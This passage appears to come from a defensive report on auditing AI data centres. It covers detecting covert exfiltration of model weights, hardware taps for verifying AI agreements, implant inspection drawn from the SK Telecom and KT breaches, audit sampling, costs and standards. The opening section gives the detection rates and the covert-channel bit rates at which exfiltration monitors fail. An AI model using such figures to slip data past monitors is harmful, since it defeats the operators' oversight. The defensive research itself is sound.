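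The operator also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues left open. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token that the method classes as dangerous. This rule missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, and gave false alarms on almost every run of 250 normal answers.

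Their alternative keeps a running score. Suppose that one normal answer in ten contains a suspicious difference. The test could multiply the score by 5.5 after such an answer and by 0.5 after any other. For normal traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. If an attack makes half of the answers suspicious, each pair of answers multiplies the score by about 2.75. Starting from 1, it passes the alarm level of 200 after roughly ten answers. The real test combines seven such scores and adjusts the multipliers as it runs. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

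The running score detected every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can change only the tokens where rounding differences are most likely. The test detected every attack of this kind on Qwen3-32B within 250 answers at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, an intruder can leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. These methods can slow the theft of a whole model, but they don't reliably stop the theft of a small secret.

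### Taps for verifying AI agreements

If countries were to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, the inspector couldn't trust the cluster's operator, so the monitoring would have to be stricter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider taps that record random samples of the traffic between servers. They think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, and note that encryption could make the samples unreadable.

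Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every link out of the data centre. It overwrites packet fields that could hide a message, sends packets on a fixed schedule to remove timing signals, and hashes the contents. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and later has to produce whatever the inspector asks to check, inside a secure facility that protects its secrets. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with a probability of

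1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 96%

Passive taps let each side monitor the other's equipment, so they don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. But the design still needs testing on real hardware. It doesn't restrict hidden messages in incoming data, so a prompt could still contain a trigger. It also assumes the operator has no other way to communicate with the cluster, such as radio, signals on the power line or changes in temperature.

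Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the boundary. Cankaya estimates that the main equipment for a 200,000-GPU data centre would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of the data centre he uses for comparison. Optical taps on the network between GPUs would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% and could record only samples.

Another approach is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and inference differently. This difference could let an inspector block large training runs but allow inference. The engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that applies the limits with DPUs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with physical monitoring, memory wiping and rerunning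 calculations on other computers, so that the inspector doesn't depend on one method.

### Physical inspection

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. It also reported undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Its anonymous sources did not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. An undocumented radio may have an innocent purpose, such as remote maintenance, but it can still provide a route around a firewall. Data centres also have large batteries and power equipment, so an inspection should cover these as well as the servers.

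The best-known claim of hidden hardware in servers remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture. It said the chips were connected to the BMC and the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story, and US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Amazon's and Apple's accounts. Supermicro later said that an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also denied. No one has publicly produced an affected board for independent examination.

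The technique is plausible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that changed a Supermicro BMC's firmware as it travelled from the flash chip to the controller. In such an attack, the flash chip can hold clean firmware, so reading the chip externally may reveal nothing wrong.

Photographs and X-rays can reveal an added chip, wire or antenna if the auditor has a trustworthy board to compare with. X-rays can also show parts hidden between the layers of a board. Both methods are much less likely to reveal a changed circuit inside a normal-looking chip. Manufacturers substitute parts between production batches, so a difference from the trusted board may be harmless.

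A radio survey can find a device only while it transmits. If a hidden modem sends a one-second signal every hour, a ten-minute survey has about a 17% chance of detecting it, while an hour-long survey should include at least one signal. A survey may never detect a receiver that stays silent while it waits for a command. The auditor can put a few suspect machines in a shielded room with a test cellular network and watch for connection attempts. The shielding also blocks the background signals that make a data centre difficult to survey.

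The building may also contain cables or equipment that the operator has not declared. Ruiloba Portilla lists inspections during construction as a way to rule out hidden rooms, but notes that they are hard to apply to existing buildings. Cameras can help show whether anyone later moves or alters the equipment, as long as the inspector can detect tampering with the cameras.

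## Auditing thousands of nodes

In April 2025, a joint team of South Korean officials and private experts began searching the servers of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, shortly after intruders copied the SIM data of almost all its subscribers. According to the final report of 4 July, as summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025), the team inspected all 42,605 servers in six rounds and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them. Of these types, 27 were versions of BPFDoor, the backdoor that stays dormant until it receives a trigger packet. Few searches of this size for dormant implants are on the public record.

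Reports of the search give running totals at each announcement instead of results for each round:

| Announcement in 2025 | Servers checked so far | Infected servers | Types of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 5 that showed signs of attack | 3 or 5 | 4 |
| 8 May | 33,000, in three rounds | "A few" more | Not given |
| 19 May | More than 30,000 | 23 | 25 |
| 4 July | 42,605, in six rounds | 28 | 33 |

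Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms Additional SKT Servers Infected with Malware* reports three infections in April, but the May figures in Kan's *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025) imply five. On either count, most of the infected servers were not among those that first looked suspicious.

In May the team dated the first malware to 15 June 2022, but in July it moved the date back to 6 August 2021. The intruders had therefore been inside for more than three years and eight months before the theft. SK Telecom missed a chance to find them in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally and staff read only one of its six logs. A vice minister said the other five would have revealed BPFDoor.

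SK Telecom had no firewall logs from 15 June 2022 to 2 December 2024, so the team could not determine whether other data had left during that time.

The team inspected the first 33,000 servers in about two weeks, which suggests that it relied on automated checks. Forensic and log analysis of individual machines was slower, and by 19 May the team had finished it for only 15 of the 23 infected servers found by then. The published accounts do not mention any check of BMCs or other firmware, so the later total of 28 infected servers is a minimum.

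### How many nodes to inspect

An AI cluster's operator may not be able to run every check on every node, particularly if a check involves opening the case. Suppose that K nodes have implants and the auditor inspects a randomly chosen share f of the cluster, using a check that finds an implant with probability s. For any one implanted node, the chance that the auditor both selects it and finds the implant is fs. The chance of missing it is 1 − fs, and the chance of missing all K is about (1 − fs)ᴷ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

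1 − (1 − fs)ᴷ

In a cluster of 10,000 nodes with 10 implants, an auditor who inspects 500 nodes has f = 0.05. With a perfect check (s = 1), the chance of finding at least one implant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

To reach 95%, fs has to be about 0.259, which means inspecting about 2,600 nodes. If the check finds only half of the implants it examines, the auditor needs about 5,200. The number of implants makes a large difference:

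| Implanted nodes among 10,000 | Chance of finding one by inspecting 500 (s = 1) | Nodes needed for 95% (s = 1) | Nodes needed for 95% (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 | Impossible in one pass |
| 10 | 40% | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 100 | 99.4% | About 300 | About 600 |

At SK Telecom, about one server in 1,500 was infected. A perfect check of 500 randomly chosen servers would have had a 28% chance of finding an infected one. To have a 95% chance, the team would have had to check about 4,300 servers, and on average it would have found only about three of the 28 infected ones. Sampling can show that a cluster has implants, but the operator then has to search every node for the rest. That search is easier because the auditor can study the first implant and look for others like it.

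The formula assumes that the auditor chooses nodes at random and that the intruder has not guessed which ones. But intruders don't spread implants evenly. At SK Telecom, the intruders entered through an internet-connected server on the management network, found unencrypted passwords there and used them to reach the servers that authenticate subscribers. The equivalent machines in an AI cluster include login nodes, job schedulers, subnet managers and the servers that store model weights. There are usually few of them, so the auditor can inspect all of them and sample the compute nodes at random.

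The auditor also needs a complete list of machines to sample from. Early in the SK Telecom investigation, officials checked 38 servers known to store phones' identification numbers, found them all clean, and announced that no such numbers had leaked. According to Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of SKT Customer Device ID Leak Raises Concerns Over Cloned Phones*, the wider search then found an infected server that had not been on the list and that temporarily stored 291,831 of the numbers.

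### When a larger sample does not help

If the check can't detect the implant, s is 0 and the formula gives 1 − 1ᴷ = 0 for any sample size. Suppose ten nodes have an implant in the BMC's firmware and nothing on the host. Running `ss -0pb` on all 10,000 hosts has no chance of finding it, but reading the BMC's flash chip in 500 nodes has about a 40% chance if the read always detects the implant. An auditor who has run one check everywhere may therefore learn more from a different check on a small sample than from repeating the first.

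The same problem can affect a check that works only some of the time. The formula treats inspections as independent, but implants from one intruder usually share code, so a check that misses one copy will probably miss the others. If there is a 50% chance that the check can detect this intruder's implant, inspecting every node still gives only a 50% chance of finding anything.

KT, another South Korean mobile operator, is an example. In May 2025 the investigators extended their search to KT and its competitor LG Uplus. Industry sources told The Korea Times that the investigators had found no signs of compromise (*Investigation into SK Telecom data breach expands to KT, LG Uplus*, 2025). Their tools could recognise 202 known variants of BPFDoor, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the Three Major Telecoms, Hacking Inspections Expand to Naver, Kakao, Coupang*.

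KT had found malware, including BPFDoor, on 43 servers between March and July 2024 and had not told the government. Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report* quotes the head of the investigation as saying that the inspection missed BPFDoor because all of it had been deleted. A forensic examination later found traces of the antivirus software that KT had used. In December the team reported 103 types of malware on 94 KT servers. *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident* says the team had inspected 33,000 servers in six rounds.

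Searching for old traces could reveal infections that someone had already removed, which a search for running malware would miss even if it covered thousands of servers. An auditor who wants to know whether a cluster was ever compromised therefore needs disk images and logs as well as a scan of what is running now. KT kept its system logs for only one or two months, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*, so the investigators couldn't rule out earlier leaks.

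### False alarms

A check that almost never makes a mistake can still produce many false alarms in a large cluster. Assume that each of 10,000 nodes has 30 components to measure and that 0.01% of measurements wrongly show a problem. One sweep then produces

10,000 × 30 × 0.0001 = 30 false alarms

The 0.01% rate is an assumption, since operators rarely publish their real rates. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, a daily sweep creates 15 hours of work. An hourly sweep produces 720 alarms a day, which take 360 hours to investigate.

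Suppose one component in the cluster has an implant and the check detects it. The auditor gets 31 alarms, of which only one, about 3%, is real. After a few weeks of false alarms, investigators may start closing them without looking.

Repeating a failed measurement removes alarms that come from a lost message or a busy device. If 1% of the false alarms recur on a second attempt, 30 false alarms per sweep fall to an average of 0.3. Repetition doesn't help if the measurement is correct but the reference value is out of date.

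Experience with Keylime, an open-source attestation system that began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, shows why reference values matter. Keylime regularly requests a signed TPM report from each machine. It can also check the IMA log, Linux's list of file hashes, against reference values for approved files. Any program missing from the approved list causes a failure, and a routine software update can replace hundreds of programs at once. Healthy machines will therefore fail if the update reaches them before the new hashes reach the verifier.

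Errors of this kind can affect many nodes at once. If an operator updates the firmware on one model of network card across the cluster and forgets to update the reference value, all 10,000 nodes raise an alarm in the same sweep. The auditor can group the alarms by the value each device reported. If 9,999 cards report the same new hash and one reports a different hash, the auditor should examine that card first. The operator still has to confirm the common hash with the vendor, because an intruder may have put the same implant on every node.

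The safest order for an update is to approve the new hashes, install the software and then withdraw the old hashes. During the installation, the verifier accepts both versions, so an intruder could keep a node on an old version with a known flaw. The operator should therefore set a date for withdrawing the old hashes.

Large cloud companies also use measurements to decide which machines are allowed to work. Google has described a system in which a production machine gets its credentials only if its boot measurements match an approved policy. This protects well against an altered boot program, but a false alarm can take a healthy machine out of service. If each of the 30 false alarms in the example removed one eight-GPU node, the cluster would lose 240 GPUs until someone fixed the problem.

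### When to inspect

Some checks need an idle or unplugged server, so the auditor should use the times when a node is already out of service:

| Time | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| On delivery | The supplier or carrier had access, and no job is running | Device certificates, attestation, and flash chips in a sample of nodes |
| After a repair | Someone opened the case or replaced a part | The new part's certificate and firmware; the IOMMU and secure boot settings |
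| Between tenants | The last customer may have had root access | All writable firmware, BMC accounts and settings |
| Between jobs | Linux is still running, but no work will be lost | Memory first, then a restart and a new attestation report |

Delivery is the best time to record each device's certificate, since the operator will need it later to detect a relayed report. But firmware recorded on delivery can already contain an implant added at the factory, so the auditor should compare it with the vendor's reference values. After a repair, the removed part is also worth checking, because if its firmware was altered, the other nodes may need inspection.

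Inspecting servers between tenants became a public concern in February 2019, when Eclypsium published a finding it called Cloudborne. The researchers rented a whole server with a Supermicro BMC from IBM's cloud. They harmlessly changed one bit of the BMC's firmware and added a BMC account. They then returned the server, rented it again, and confirmed from its serial numbers that it was the same machine. IBM's cleaning process had removed the added account but not the altered firmware. A real implant could have survived the same way and remained on the server for the next customer.

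IBM replied that it had begun reinstalling the factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the latest version. It also said it would erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. Ignoring the reported version was important to the fix, but an implant like iLOBleed could still fake the reinstallation if the BMC's existing firmware carries it out.

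Some cloud companies have moved this job to separate hardware. Amazon's Nitro system includes a security chip that prevents the customer's operating system from writing to the server's firmware. Oracle says that a separate root-of-trust card reinstalls firmware on its bare-metal servers before a new customer gets them. Neither design relies on the component that the previous customer may have altered, but customers can't easily check either one. A customer who rents from a smaller provider should ask which chips' firmware the provider rewrites, which component does the rewriting and what evidence the provider keeps.

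With the provider's permission, a customer can repeat Eclypsium's test, but getting the same server back is difficult. If the provider assigns servers at random from a pool of 200, a customer who rents 20 has a 10% chance of getting the original one. The provider can run the test much more easily by making a harmless change to one server's firmware and checking whether the normal cleaning process removes it.

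### What it costs to take out a node

To drain a node, an operator stops sending it new jobs and waits for the current one to finish or move elsewhere. A rough cost estimate assumes that a GPU-hour is worth $4, a technician costs $75 an hour and the node is out of service for four hours. Copying the contents of the flash chips of four management controllers takes two of those hours, and shutting down, restarting and testing the server takes the other two.

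| Cost for one eight-GPU node | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost GPU time | 8 × 4 × $4 | $128 |
| Labour | 2 × $75 | $150 |
| **Total** | | **$278** |

Inspecting 2,600 nodes would cost about $720,000 and inspecting all 10,000 about $2.8 million. Both are small compared with the cluster's price of several billion dollars. Labour is a bigger constraint, because inspecting the sample of 2,600 would take 5,200 hours, or 13 weeks for ten technicians working 40 hours a week.

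Taking a node out of a running training job costs much more. Suppose the job uses 6,144 GPUs and must stop for ten minutes while a spare node takes over and the model reloads from its last saved state. The pause alone wastes 1,024 GPU-hours, or about $4,100 at the same price. The auditor can avoid this cost by inspecting nodes when they fail or between jobs.

Failures are common in large training runs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Some of these would have taken a server out of service, so an auditor could inspect it while it was offline. But inspecting only failed nodes could miss a well-made implant, which might never cause a fault. The auditor should also inspect randomly chosen nodes and keep the choice secret until the inspection starts, so that nobody can clean them first.

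An operator can also spread the work over time. Technicians who inspect 100 different nodes a day will cover 2,600 in 26 days. If the cluster contains ten implants and the check never misses one, they will have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one by then. By comparison, the intruders at SK Telecom spent three years and eight months inside its systems.

### Who should do the audit

Five kinds of auditor could inspect a cluster, with very different access:

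| Auditor | What it can normally reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every node, the networks and the building | May hide what it finds; an insider may be responsible |
| Tenant | Linux on its own nodes, and any signed reports the provider shares | Usually can't reach the BMC, the DPU or the switches |
| Vendor | Source code, reference values and signing systems for its own parts | Has an interest in its own products; sees little of the running cluster |
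| Outside firm | Whatever its contract allows | Depends on the operator for access and for the list of machines |
| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | May arrive years after the intrusion; may have its own reasons to want access |

The operator is in the best position to run regular checks, but the KT case shows why its own reports may not be enough. The maximum fine for not reporting the infections was 30 million won, or about $21,000. Disclosing them could cost far more. The government told SK Telecom to let customers leave without a termination fee, and KT later had to do the same. An operator that weighs only these costs has little reason to report an implant.

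South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) later accused KT of going further. In The Korea Herald's *KT hit with W54b penalty over data breach* (2026), a PIPC official described signs of "an organized attempt to conceal the incident" and said someone had wiped the logs of 10 infected machines. The PIPC counted 38 infected servers, all in KT's IT service network, while the ministry's total for KT was 94. LG Uplus is also accused of disposing of servers before investigators could examine them. An operator can protect against such loss of evidence by sending copies of its logs and attestation reports to an outside party as it creates them.

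State investigators could legally search SK Telecom's whole network, which no tenant or vendor could have done. But they began only after the theft, and their first inspection of KT found nothing. One of the cases that led to the KT findings began when outside contractors discovered breaches during security inspections.

It therefore makes sense for the operator to run automated checks on every node, and for an outside firm to choose a random sample and watch technicians copy the flash chips. The vendor can supply hashes to check the copies against, and tenants can get signed reports for the nodes they rent. If a government needs to know whether an operator is telling the truth, its inspectors should choose the sample themselves and bring their own equipment.

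### What the standards ask for

No widely used standard sets a number of nodes to inspect for implants. The main documents deal with different parts of the problem.

NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-193 in 2018. It covers the firmware of servers and other computers, including BMCs, network cards and GPUs. Its three principles are that a device should protect its firmware and critical settings from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover to a trustworthy state. The guidelines are mainly for manufacturers, but operators can also use them when choosing servers. A server that nominally follows them may still have a flaw in its signature checks, as Supermicro's boards did.

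SP 800-234, which NIST published in May 2026, is more relevant because it covers high-performance computing systems, including those that train AI models. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, while trying to limit the effect on performance. The group included people from NASA, the US Department of Defense and several national laboratories that run supercomputers.

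They start from the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls, which already requires organisations to check the integrity of software and firmware, use independent assessors and inspect components for tampering. Inspections can be random, at fixed intervals or in response to a warning sign, but the organisation decides how often they happen and which components they cover. NIST intends the moderate set for systems whose compromise would cause serious harm, and has a stricter set for severe or catastrophic harm. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its model weights would have good reason to use the stricter set.

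RAND, an American research organisation, takes the attacker as its starting point. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
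| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

These levels can help an operator choose which checks to run. A developer aiming for SL3 should at least check every host and BMC account, since an insider can use an ordinary password to install an implant. At SL4, attestation and external reads of flash chips become hard to avoid, because a state has the resources to write a firmware implant. At SL5, audits also have to cover hardware altered before delivery. RAND does not set sample sizes for any of these checks, and it expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

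The South Korean investigators told SK Telecom to check all its assets for security weaknesses at least once a quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"*. For a cluster of 10,000 nodes, that means about 110 nodes a day. A script can easily check that many, but copying four flash chips in every node at the same pace would take about 38 full-time technicians.
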